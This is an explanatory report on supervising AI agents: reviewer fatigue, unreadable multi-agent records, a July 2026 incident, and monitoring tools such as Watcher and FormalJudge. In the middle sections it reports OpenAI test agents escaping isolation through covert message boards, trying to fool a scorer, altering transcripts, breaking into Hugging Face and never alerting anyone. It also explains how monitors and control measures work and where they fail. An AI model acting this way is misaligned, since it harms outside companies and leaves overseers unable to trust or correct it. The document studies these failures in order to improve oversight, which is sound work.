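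Organisations can test their own reviewers in the same way, by planting known errors. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi suggest that a reviewer who misses them should get a break, a different task or more training. A few planted errors are enough to tell an attentive reviewer from one who is barely looking. If a reviewer catches each error with probability $p$, the chance of catching at least four out of five is

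$$5p^4(1-p) + p^5$$

A reviewer who catches 90% of errors passes this test 92% of the time. One who catches 13.6%, the average in Anthropic's experiment, passes about once in 650 attempts. The experiment shows that planted errors can measure attention, but it didn't test whether using them regularly makes reviewers more attentive. Planted errors also have to be harmless if someone approves them. Anthropic made sure of this by changing only the words on the screen.

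Mitchell and her co-authors also suggest tracking how long people spend on each review. If the time falls while the approval rate stays the same, reviewers may have stopped reading. But this is workplace surveillance, which employers could use for other purposes, and a reviewer who knows about it can leave the page open for longer.

### Whether supervision wears people down

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi's central claim is that "oversight degrades the overseer" in ways that go beyond fatigue. Good oversight requires attention, critical judgement and knowledge of the work. People maintain these abilities by using them, but someone who supervises agents does less of the work and has fewer chances to weigh evidence or solve problems. They therefore get worse at supervising and may rely on the agents even more.

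*Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, makes this harder to notice. People are also more likely to agree with a suggestion if they see it before forming their own view. If the café's manager sees "pay £1,200" first, she may look for reasons why that figure is right.

The most worrying part of the argument is that training could weaken oversight further. Companies may use people's approvals to judge and train their agents. Tired overseers are more likely to approve confident explanations that are easy to skim, so training on those approvals would make such explanations more common. That would encourage overseers to check even less, and the next round of training would use worse approvals. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility and don't demonstrate it in a real system.

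Much of their evidence comes from other kinds of automation. The idea that operators lose touch with a process goes back to Bainbridge, and the support for tracking approvals includes a 2017 study of alert fatigue in a medical decision-support system. Other evidence comes from studies of chatbots, including one that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Writing an essay with AI is a different task from checking an agent's actions, and reduced connectivity doesn't by itself show that someone has become a worse supervisor.

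There is much stronger evidence that people's attention fades when they supervise agents than that their skills do. The paper's evidence on agents comes mainly from interviews with developers, developers' accounts of how dull the work is, and Anthropic's description of approval fatigue. One interviewed developer spent a long time working out how to change a font size because an agent had written the code, but that shows unfamiliarity with the code rather than a loss of skill. Anthropic's experiment adds direct evidence that people miss dangerous actions, but neither it nor the interviews compared people's abilities before and after months of supervising agents.

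Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine gives people results to judge, whereas an agent asks them to authorise actions, often in the middle of a long plan. They also expect agents to change faster than people can adjust.

Usage data gives the objection some support. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with its agents. According to jc-aiwiki's summary, users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 or more did so in over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent) to about 9%. Experienced users may have moved from approving every step (being "in the loop") to stepping in when something looks wrong (being "on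 the loop").

But they may also have given the agent harder tasks, which went wrong more often. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* stresses that interruptions rose only a little compared with the freedom users gave the agent. Most turns lasted under a minute, which made stepping in fairly easy. But the very longest turns grew from less than 25 minutes to more than 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, and few people would watch for that long.

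Mitchell and colleagues propose deliberate pauses to protect overseers' judgement. Before a consequential action, an agent might ask what evidence would change the overseer's mind, or have them record their own answer before it shows its own. In the second case, the café's manager would have to work out what the chain owed before she saw the £1,200. Experiments with older AI decision aids have found that such steps can reduce overreliance, but that people tend to dislike them. The agents would also save the manager little time if she calculated every payment herself, so this remedy suits large payments or a random sample.

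Other proposals include compulsory breaks, regular practice without AI, and rotation, in which people take turns at supervising or switch to other work. These proposals draw on research into fatigue and skill in other settings, and Mitchell and colleagues don't report trials with people who oversee agents. If people rotate during a long run, the person who takes over may be alert but won't know what has happened so far. The plant operators who came in early to get a feel for the process were trying to solve the same problem.

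### Readable records that nobody can put together

More reviewers, or better rested ones, would relieve saturation, but they would help less with *illegibility*, in which people can read every record but nobody can fit the records together into a full account. Passi and Singh describe a task in which five agents in a system called Magentic-One worked out which two American cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words.

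A person could read that in about half an hour, which is a long time to spend on a trivia question. Worse, the reader might still not know why the agents treated one answer as authoritative or changed strategy partway through, because the evidence is scattered among plans, records of actions, tool calls and memory. The laboratory's one-frame error was hard to see for a similar reason. Each file was correct by its own way of counting, and the mistake arose only when an agent combined them.

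Reid and colleagues list saturation separately from the danger that agents' messages will drift into a form people can't read. A swarm can be illegible without such drift. The notes in the coffee swarm were in plain English, yet reviewers who divided the transcripts among themselves could each have reasonably approved what they read.

Tools that search and summarise records are the most promising remedy, because they can bring scattered evidence together. In the *Level Up!* survey, 79% of developers already used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed a developer who had an agent trace the flow of data through large changes and draw a diagram, to check that all the parts were there and properly connected. Passi and Singh propose an interface that lets a person click on part of a result to see the steps that produced it.

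A summary can also hide the problem. Passi and Singh warn that an agent's account of its own reasoning may be incomplete or false, and Mitchell and colleagues recommend checking summaries against the raw logs. Of the developers surveyed, 89% said they checked whether AI comments on a pull request were valid, but a comment on one change is much easier to verify than a summary of several hundred transcripts.

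Neither the survey nor the interviews measured whether these tools help people find mistakes that span several agents. One way to test this would be to plant errors that can't be found by reading any one transcript alone. The café chain could change the number of bags in a copy of one agent's record, leave the payment in another agent's record unchanged, and see whether a reviewer with a search tool notices the mismatch.

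## The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026 about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents spent several days writing to one another on a message board they had set up themselves. OpenAI had intended each of them to work alone. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nine days after the agents first got in, OpenAI worked out that they were responsible.

Most of what outsiders know comes from two reports published on 26 August. One is OpenAI's technical report. The other is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), for which Hjalmar Wijk, Ajeya Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt examined the agents' records at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do and how risky they are. Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies ways of keeping AI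 systems under control.

### A test with impossible tasks

The agents were taking ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can break into a program through one particular flaw. An agent proves success by submitting a "flag", a piece of data hidden behind the program's defences. On 7 July OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents, each in its own sealed-off environment, and some had budgets large enough to run for days. For these agents, OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards that its public products use, to measure the models' full ability.

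Many of the tasks had no solution because the flaw named in the task couldn't lead to the flag. The test's creators estimate that this mistake affects 30% to 40% of the programs. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

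Agents that couldn't solve their task looked for ways to cheat and found a store of software packages that all the environments shared. They discovered they could leave notes there for one another. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and collaborate with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to produce the right flag for any task without solving it. They didn't submit these flags because they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject flags obtained the wrong way. They spent days looking for a way around this check, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to try to find out how the scoring worked. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI used no such scorer, so the agents could have got full marks at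 once. A false belief had also misled agents in the AI Village, where four of them searched for a mailing list for four days, but this time it led hundreds of agents to break into another company.

### What OpenAI was watching

The table combines the two reports. Times are in Coordinated Universal Time.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Agents in training began to leave one another notes in the shared store, and some reached the internet | An internal team saw an agent using the board and noticed forbidden internet access |
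| 26–27 June | Agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator access to the store | A security tool raised an alarm. Responders traced it to the run and found the board, but on-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop |
| 4–6 July | Heavy use by agents put the store out of action | Responders discovered the takeover and replaced the store, which erased the board |
| 7–8 July | New agents started and set up new boards | OpenAI had approved the restart |
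| 11 July | Agents got into Hugging Face's systems at about 04:40, and hundreds had joined by the afternoon | OpenAI reports no alarm |
| 12–13 July | Many agents stopped at about 01:30 on the 12th, for unknown reasons. Others carried on | Hugging Face locked them out on the 13th |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the attack. OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| 19–21 July | Agents broke further into OpenAI's own systems | An alarm went off on the 19th. OpenAI made the connection on the 20th and announced it on the 21st |

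OpenAI's monitoring covered its machines much better than its agents. The security tool could detect unusual network traffic or account use. OpenAI also had models that monitored agents' reasoning, but it had used them mainly on agents that wrote code for its staff, and much less on research runs like this one. Neither report mentions a person or a model reading the agents' reasoning during the attack.

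People at OpenAI had nevertheless seen the board twice before July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents didn't realise in early July that the board existed or why it mattered. The responders treated the takeover as a software fault, closed the route the agents had used and reported the flaw to the store's developer. But some of the agents that started on 7 July ran on a model that had been in training while the earlier board was active, and within a day agents had found another way to leave notes.

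The agents acted slowly enough for people to stop them. More than two days passed between the first message on the main board and the first break-in at Hugging Face, whereas Knight Capital's staff had 45 minutes. An overseer who had seen the board on 9 July would have had time to read some of it, ask a colleague and shut down the runs. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, although it makes this claim in hindsight.

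OpenAI discovered its own part in the attack almost by accident. While investigating the alarm of 19 July, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them in response to the attack. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) names this as his favourite detail. Hugging Face's own investigation had also found the name of one of OpenAI's servers.

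### How the agents organised themselves

The main board began on the evening of 8 July, when an agent stuck on an impossible task asked for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Other agents had set up a different board about five hours before this one, but it never became as popular.

The agent that started the main board had a limited budget. About ten hours after its first message, a second agent with the same task and a much larger budget found the board, and the first agent sent it a file of notes. The second agent became the main coordinator. It wrote in its reasoning that there were "too many duplicate efforts" and sent out hundreds of assignments.

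While the coordinator was active, it sent about 10% of assignments on the board. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of the work to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, Wijk and colleagues found 9 that had received work originating with the coordinator. Because the sample was small, the true share could be anywhere from about 17% to 48%.

The group started as a strict swarm, with no director, and acquired one because an agent began handing out work and others accepted it. That agent's share of the assignments fell from about 20% on 9 July to about 5% on 11 July, when other agents were leading the attack on Hugging Face. The analysis identified eleven main coordinators of the attack, all of whom had stopped by early on 12 July, along with a large part of the group. Some of the remaining agents still downloaded Hugging Face's source code the next day, so stopping the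 leaders alone would probably not have ended the attack.

Some experiments that could help the group required an agent to risk its own task. The coordinator assigned several long-running agents to recruit volunteers. The recruiters looked for agents that had little budget left, or that expected the scorer to reject them because they had already seen their flag. One recruiter told a reluctant agent that its result could "save hundreds". An agent with a very large budget left hesitated, then wrote: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Several volunteers crashed or ended their own runs.

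OpenAI's agents had separate tasks and scores, yet most shared information freely. This is surprising because in an experiment by Jha and colleagues, agents rewarded only for their own success often stopped sharing what they knew. According to OpenAI, its agents had learned in training that collaboration is beneficial and applied this where nobody had intended it.

The agents also developed rules for the things they shared. A shared file could have an "owner", and any agent could post "HOLD" or "VETO" to make others wait. Once, a shared file disappeared and its owner didn't respond. Another agent had a copy but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could write to the file. It looked up how the group had handled an earlier case and announced a countdown. When no one objected, it restored the file, and the owner later thanked it.

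At other times the rules were a formality. One agent put a riskier proposal to the board, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead when none came. On 13 July an agent posted under another's name by mistake and triggered an unwanted action. Some agents then began signing their messages cryptographically so that others could verify the sender. By the end of that day 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages, though at least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

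### Refusals, and the absence of any report

Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% still joined in. One gave its reasoning as "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

Direct orders seem to explain only a small part of this. Wijk and colleagues had a model label the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several per agent. The model labeled 97 as wanting access to the scorer or information about it, 25 as having an assignment and 21 as wanting to help other agents. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels carefully.

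The clearest refusal came from an agent that described the activity as malicious and decided to avoid it. Another chose not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines because of the "huge ethical risks", but kept using its stolen access. A third asked the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset from a compromised account. An agent named 38148C vetoed this as manipulation of a real person, and the third agent complied. The agent that first got into Hugging Face was also named 38148C, so an overseer who saw only the veto might have mistaken 38148C for one of the careful agents.

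No agent alerted a person. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered it, or fewer than one in 200. Some wrote that reporting wasn't their task, and others that they had nobody to tell, although they didn't look for a way to report. A few took their concerns to the board instead. OpenAI might have received a warning if it had given the agents an obvious place to send one, but most of them never wanted to send one.

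### Six days of reconstruction

OpenAI invited Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt for two days at the end of July and then asked them back twice, for six days in all. It set the dates they could examine, agreed with them on seven questions, and could remove confidential information from their report. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models for free.

They began with about 80 transcripts and 150,000 entries from the board, and ended with about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries. Agents had split some 6,000 files into fragments to post them, and these fragments made up most of the entries. About 63,000 entries were ordinary messages. Counting each fragment separately is why the same board can hold both "over 70,000 messages and files" and more than a million entries.

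The investigators' understanding changed as the records grew. At the second visit they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. These turned out to contain only about 30% of the agents' activity in the attack. The investigators didn't discover until the third visit that agents had altered some of the records. They found alterations in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. These alterations were all small and easy to spot, but the investigators couldn't rule out subtler ones.

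To test whether the final set was complete, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and had an agent look for the source of each one. It found the exact action for 93, and the investigators believe that agents in the set were behind six more. They conclude that the set includes the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity, but a sample of 100 is too small to rule out a figure slightly below 95%.

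Nobody could have read all of this in six days. OpenAI withheld the exact lengths of the transcripts, which Wijk and colleagues describe as "often many millions of tokens". The following is therefore only an estimate. It assumes 2 million tokens per transcript, three-quarters of a word per token, a reading speed of 250 words a minute and a working year of 2,000 hours:

$$\frac{1{,}300 \times 2{,}000{,}000 \times 0.75 \text{ words}}{250 \times 60 \times 2{,}000 \text{ words per year}} = 65 \text{ years}$$

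One person would need about 65 working years to read the transcripts, and two and a half times as long if the average transcript had 5 million tokens. About 900 people would have had to read day and night for roughly six days to keep up with the agents as they produced the transcripts.

The board was far smaller. Reading its 63,000 messages at ten seconds each would take 175 hours, so two people taking no breaks could have kept up on average. They wouldn't have understood much, because the messages were dense strings of abbreviations that the investigators also struggled to interpret. But OpenAI had intended these agents to have no contact, so a single message, even one nobody could understand, was enough to show that the isolation had failed.

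### Agents investigating agents

The investigators gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed large trees of sub-agents. They ran twelve searches across the full set of transcripts, each for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people or helping other agents. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was often hard to follow and often didn't highlight the most important findings. The investigators ran into oversight saturation themselves: they checked what they could and had to trust the agents for much of the rest.

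The investigators acknowledge several errors. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and they didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The search for altered records missed alterations they knew about from other evidence. They think a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*, one researcher jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation", after the slang for careless AI output.

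Bias in the analysis is harder to find than error. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-sounding description, and the analysis did not plainly call this deceptive. Wijk and colleagues worry that such summaries make the agents look more innocent than they were. They also worry that the summaries overstate how impressive and well coordinated the agents were, which would make the swarm look more dangerous.

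About 5% of the attacking agents had also run on GPT-5.6 Sol, so the investigators were asking it to report on the conduct of other copies of itself. They saw no sign that it lied, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed. They couldn't use the internal research model for comparison because OpenAI had cut off access to it.

Some findings depend on all this much less than others. The number of messages comes from the board itself, where messages were sorted by fixed text patterns. A plain text search for the board's address found 1,196 transcripts, which supports the figure of 1,200 agents. But the figure of 700 attackers depends on a model's judgement of what counts as taking part, and the findings about the agents' motives depend on its reading of their reasoning.

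The two reports differ on the agents' motives. OpenAI writes that the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. Fortune (2026) gave the same explanation in July, quoting a Hugging Face employee who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". In the later analysis, about 60% of the agents that joined in the busiest hour were mainly trying to understand the scorer, and about 30% were mainly looking for solutions or other agents' transcripts. The difference matters for supervision because an agent that studies the scorer in order to mislead it goes beyond stealing test answers and works against the people who check its work.

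The reports also disagree about the altered records. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors rely on, but the investigators found alterations in transcripts OpenAI had given them. Both could be right if the monitors use a different copy. The agents wrote almost exclusively about fooling the automatic scorer rather than people, but the investigators still ended up reading the altered records.

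### An outlier or a warning

OpenAI describes the incident as "an outlier scenario" that combined impossible tasks, a very persistent model and messages from other agents. The evidence on impossible tasks is strong, since nearly all the tasks on the board were ones no model had solved. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to join the board. In OpenAI's preliminary tests, the model's tendency to break into forbidden systems fell more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software that customers get. The isolation was also weak, because every environment had access to a store that wasn't designed to keep users apart.

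These conditions are less unusual than the word "outlier" suggests. OpenAI says that the scale of its training makes it hard to ensure that every problem can be solved as intended. The first note in May came from an agent that needed a missing protein database file, a problem unrelated to hacking. OpenAI also found that serious cases of unauthorised communication rose sharply during one of the training runs behind the research model. Ordinary work includes impossible tasks too. If the café chain told a persistent agent with wide access to find a delivery note that the supplier had thrown away, the agent might start searching places it shouldn't.

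The incident can be read as a warning about swarms because of what the agents did together. Some agents volunteered to end their own runs and left behind information that a single agent couldn't have collected and then used. When one agent posted a working way into Hugging Face, the share of agents on the board taking part rose from about 20% to over 90%. OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of AI agents going on the offensive without authorisation. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model also found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access.

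Wijk and colleagues say they can't easily tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them. Individual agents made the most important discoveries in the attack, and the group looked for a general way past the scorer but didn't find one during the period under investigation. Neither report includes the obvious test, which would be to run the same agents with the same tasks and budgets but no board, in properly sealed environments.

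A third reading focuses on OpenAI's staff and procedures. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), from the security advisory firm IANS, points to gaps in monitoring and governance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists signals that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have led to an earlier response.

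This reading has the firmest support because it doesn't depend on what the agents wanted or how well they cooperated. On 27 June the responders knew that agents in a running test were using an improvised message board, and they were able to stop the test. They could decide to do so without reading 65 years of transcripts, as long as they recognised that agents communicating without permission was reason enough. OpenAI is only now writing a rule for when staff must escalate such a case.

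## Using AI to monitor AI agents

After the incident, OpenAI decided that AI models should read far more of what its agents do. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* sets the goal of monitoring every workload in which a model has access to tools. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Apollo x Tailscale* (2026) that human attention becomes the bottleneck once an organisation goes from one experimental agent to hundreds. The company sells a monitor called Watcher and explains in detail how it works, but the performance figures come from Apollo itself.

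### From a recorded action to a decision

Watcher attaches to coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex and intercepts each tool call before it runs. Apollo Research's *Announcing Watcher Live* describes these stages:

1. Watcher records the session, including the user's requests, the agent's messages and its tool calls. Apollo found that monitors nearly always do better with more of this context. Leaving out what the tools sent back saves a lot of money and costs only a little accuracy.
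2. Fixed rules settle the easy cases. By default, actions that only read something go through. In Apollo's own traffic, the rules approve or refuse 55% of actions.
3. A cheap, fast model scores the rest from 1 (harmless) to 10 (catastrophic). Apollo chose one that tends to pass on too much rather than too little, and it sends about 6% of all actions to the next stage.
4. A stronger model reads more of the transcript and gives the final score.
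5. If the score reaches a threshold, which is 6 by default, Watcher either blocks the action or asks the user. Fewer than one action in 1,000 gets blocked.

The score measures how far an action takes things out of the user's control or how clearly it shows that the agent has stopped following the user's intent. Sending money without clear permission scores 9. Starting an unmonitored sub-agent with broad permissions scores 8, even if the sub-agent hasn't done anything yet.

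Only some actions need a check this fast. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) reports that in March 2026 an agent inside Meta exposed sensitive data for two hours before anyone caught it. A later review can't undo a leak like that, but it can catch an agent that is drifting from its task. Apollo Research's *Watcher* therefore adds "trailing" monitors, which periodically reread a stretch of the session and can insert a suggestion into the agent's context. These monitors can use slower, more capable models because the agent doesn't wait for their results. AI companies also check finished transcripts of their internal agents for signs of sabotage. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes the usual arrangement, in which a model flags suspicious transcripts and people judge them.

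OpenAI's plan also calls for its monitors to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the people paged can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. In June, uncertainty wasn't a reason to stop. A pause can still come up to an hour after the monitors find a problem, which would have been soon enough at Hugging Face but too late at Knight Capital.

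OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company used findings from the investigation to improve its monitor's detection of these kinds of behaviour. The company's claim that the monitor would have caught the July activity in time is therefore weak evidence of how the monitor would handle new kinds of behaviour.

Apollo planted failures in records of real work, then tested Watcher on 1,965 tool calls from 900 sessions. Watcher caught 92.9% of the most serious failures (scores of 8 to 10) and blocked no harmless action. A researcher labelled just over 100 steps by hand, and AI models extended the labelling to the rest. These results look excellent, but the test was small compared with real use, where a large company's agents might take 1,965 actions every few seconds.

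### Ten harmful actions in ten million

Suppose a company's agents take 10 million actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. A monitor detects 95% of harmful actions and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of harmless ones. On an average day it raises 9.5 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones. The chance that any given alarm is true is

$$P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{9.5}{9.5 + 10{,}000} \approx 0.1\%$$

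At 3 minutes each, the alarms would take 500 hours a day to review, or five hours for each of 100 people. Each reviewer would check about 100 alarms a day and see a real one about every ten days. In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, people's attention faded in much less than ten days.

Three minutes may also be too short for a reviewer to assess an alarm. Srikumar and Nguyen give the example of an agent that a bank uses to take on new clients. The reviewer has to decide whether the agent's judgement was defensible or discriminatory, which requires knowledge of banking as well as skill at sorting alerts.

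Better detection does little to reduce the review workload. A detector that caught every harmful action but had the same false-alarm rate would find, on average, one more harmful action every two days, and its alerts would still take 500 hours to review. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.001% would reduce the review time to about 5 hours.

But a rate that low is hard to demonstrate. Even if all 1,965 actions in Apollo's test had been harmless and the monitor had flagged none of them, the true rate could still be as high as 0.15%, at the usual 95% confidence level. That could mean 15,000 false alarms a day in this example. To show that the rate is below 0.001%, a company would have to run the monitor on about 300,000 harmless actions without a false alarm.

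A second stage can reduce false alarms more easily. Suppose a stronger model examines every alarm, confirms 95% of the true ones and rejects 99% of the false ones. People would then receive about 109 alarms a day, and one in twelve would be real.

| | Alarms a day | Harmful actions among them | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stage | 10,010 | 9.5 | 500 |
| Second stage rejects 99% of false alarms | 109 | 9.0 | 5.5 |
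| Second stage rejects 70% of false alarms | 3,009 | 9.0 | 150 |

However, both models now have to flag an action for it to be detected, so overall detection falls from 95% to about 90%. The last row shows what happens if the models tend to make the same mistakes. Because the second model sees only cases the first one has flagged, its score on a general test may be a poor guide to how well it sorts them.

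Nobody looks again at what the first stage lets through, which is why Apollo wants a cheap model that passes on too much. At 10 million actions a day, its 6% would be 600,000 actions for the stronger model. If a cheap check costs a twentieth as much as a strong one, and the rules settle 55% of actions for nothing, the cost relative to giving every action a strong check is

$$0.45 \times \tfrac{1}{20} + 0.06 \approx 8\%$$

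Apollo's "Lite" version passes fewer actions to a cheaper second model. It adds 1% to 3% to the cost of running the agents, compared with 3% to 5% for the standard version, and catches 88.4% of the most serious failures.

### What no single transcript contains

All these figures concern single actions. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, points out that installing a package, looking up a password and sending a request to an outside server each look ordinary. Only the sequence is a breach, so a monitor has to evaluate the whole chain. A monitor that flags 0.1% of ordinary-looking actions will flag at least one step in about 2% of 20-step chains, whether or not the chain is harmful.

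A trailing monitor can see such a chain when one agent carries it out, but when several agents each take a step, no transcript contains the whole chain. In the coffee swarm, one instance paid while another was still looking for the delivery note, and neither did anything that deserves a high score. The error was paying before the search was finished. One feature that sets agents apart from earlier AI systems, according to the research review *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), is that a group can behave in ways that nobody could predict from its members.

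In a similar case in July, according to OpenAI, one agent recognised that it shouldn't do unauthorised damage to Hugging Face's systems, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline. A monitor that read only the first agent's transcript might have been reassured, and the "GO" post meant little without that transcript.

Still, a monitor that read one agent at a time would probably have been enough in the July incident, if OpenAI had been running one. Many of the agents wrote openly that they were breaking into another company, and OpenAI's preliminary tests found that the reviewing model it offers to Codex users would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript tested. So the incident isn't good evidence that monitors must read agents together. That matters more for failures like the coffee payment, in which no agent does anything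 suspicious.

### Watching the links between agents

One way to find such failures is to record the system as an *interaction graph*. Each agent and each document is a point, and an arrow runs between two points whenever information passes from one to the other. For a payment $p$, let $R$ be the set of documents it should depend on, and $A(p)$ the set whose contents reached the paying agent, directly or through other agents. Software can then check whether

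$$R \subseteq A(p)$$

For the coffee invoice, $R$ contains the invoice, the order and the delivery note, but $A(p)$ contains only the first two. The check fails, so the £1,200 isn't paid, even though every note on the board was true. The check doesn't need a model to judge what the notes mean. But it can't detect that an agent opened the delivery note for the wrong week, because the arrow in the graph would look the same.

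A graph can also show when several agents are repeating one source. In the AI Village, every arrow about the mailing list would have led back to o3.

Graphs work best when agents should not be communicating at all, as was the case for OpenAI's test agents. But the log has to cover more than official messages. Those agents wrote to one another through directory names in a shared package store, so a log of OpenAI's collaboration tool would have missed these messages. When agents are supposed to communicate, the monitor has to decide which patterns of communication are strange. Most strange patterns will be harmless, so false alarms are again a problem.

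Another proposal is to make the messages between agents easier to check. *Advanced integration of large language models for autonomous systems*, an editorial introducing seven research articles, recommends turning agents' free text into objects that people can inspect, such as a list of sub-problems or a proposed action. Software should validate these objects before they become a database query or a command. For the cafés, the handoff to the paying agent could be a form with separate fields for the bags ordered, invoiced and delivered. An empty "delivered" field is easier to notice than a fact missing from a two-sentence message. However, like the documents in MetaGPT, a completed form can still contain a wrong number.

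Jeremiah Bohr brings several of these ideas together as *coordination transparency*, in an article in the journal *AI and Society* (January 2026). Bohr argues that rules designed for human decision-makers create "governance illusions" when outcomes emerge from coordination among machines. An interface suggests that somebody is in control, while the machines coordinate beyond the reach of effective intervention. Explaining each agent's output afterwards doesn't solve this, because the behaviour arises between the agents. The proposal has four parts, which might look like this for the coffee swarm:

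- *Interaction logging* records who posted each note on the board and who read it.
- *Live coordination monitoring* follows the pattern as it forms, and notices that the agents are moving towards a payment while one of them is still searching.
- *Intervention hooks* are places where a person or a program can step in, such as a switch that freezes the board.
- *Boundary conditions* set limits on what the agents may do together, such as making no payment until the search has finished.

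OpenAI is building something close to an intervention hook, a tool that can halt all evaluation runs or all agents of a given type at once. In July that would have been more useful than stopping agents one by one. Bohr's article is theoretical, though, and doesn't establish how many failures such monitoring would catch or how many false alarms it would raise. Someone also has to decide which patterns justify a halt.

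There is also little agreement on what a record of coordination should contain. *So There's a Catch-22 Here* (Naik, Passi and colleagues, 2026), a study of early adopters who build multi-agent systems, describes transparency in these systems as "under-defined". Srikumar and Nguyen propose a shared format that lists which model ran, which tools it used and what data it read, with rules on who may see the record and how long a company keeps it. Without a shared format, the cafés couldn't easily combine their records with those of the supplier's agent, even if the supplier agreed to share them.

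### Proofs in place of verdicts

A model that monitors agents gives an opinion, and it can be wrong or open to persuasion. Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *FORMALJUDGE*, try to confine the model to small factual questions and leave the verdict to software that can prove things. Their system works in four steps:

1. A language model breaks the user's request into simple facts to establish, each of which depends on only a small part of the transcript.
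2. Ordinary software reads off the facts it can, such as prices and dates. A language model answers the remaining questions.
3. The system writes the user's requirements as logical formulas in Dafny, a programming language designed for proofs.
4. A program called a *solver* works out whether the facts satisfy every formula. The same facts and formulas always give the same verdict.

In the paper's example, a user asks for a trip to Paris for at most $800 and adds that, if the agent books a flight, the hotel must start on the day of arrival. The agent books a flight that lands on 16 March and a hotel from 15 March, for $750 in all. The solver checks

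$$750 \le 800 \;\wedge\; (\text{flight} \Rightarrow \text{check-in} \ge \text{arrival})$$

The first part holds and the second fails, so the system rejects the booking. A model judging the whole transcript at once might well have missed the one-day gap.

The formula in the example also contains a mistake. The user asked for a hotel booking that starts *on* the day of arrival, but the formula accepts any later day too. A booking from 17 March would leave the traveller without a room for a night and still pass, with a proof. The solver guarantees only that the conclusion follows from the formula, not that the language model wrote the right formula.

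Zhou and colleagues tested the system on the behaviour of seven agent models and report an average improvement of 16.6% over judging by a language model. The table gives average accuracy across the seven, calculated from their detailed results. (On these numbers, the gain over a plain judge is 17.7 percentage points, slightly more than the headline figure.)

| Benchmark | What the judge has to detect | Plain model judge | Judge that writes Python checks | FormalJudge |
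|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench | Unsafe use of tools | 59.9% | 66.4% | 76.2% |
| VitaBench | Broken requirements in deliveries, bookings and travel | 66.2% | 69.8% | 74.8% |
| Deceivers | Agents that invent results instead of admitting failure | 65.4% | 74.7% | 93.7% |

The gain is largest for invented results, perhaps because a claim such as "I saved the file" is easy to compare with what the agent did. A small model using the method caught more than 90% of deceptions by a model ten times its size. Judges without the method got worse as the agents grew larger.

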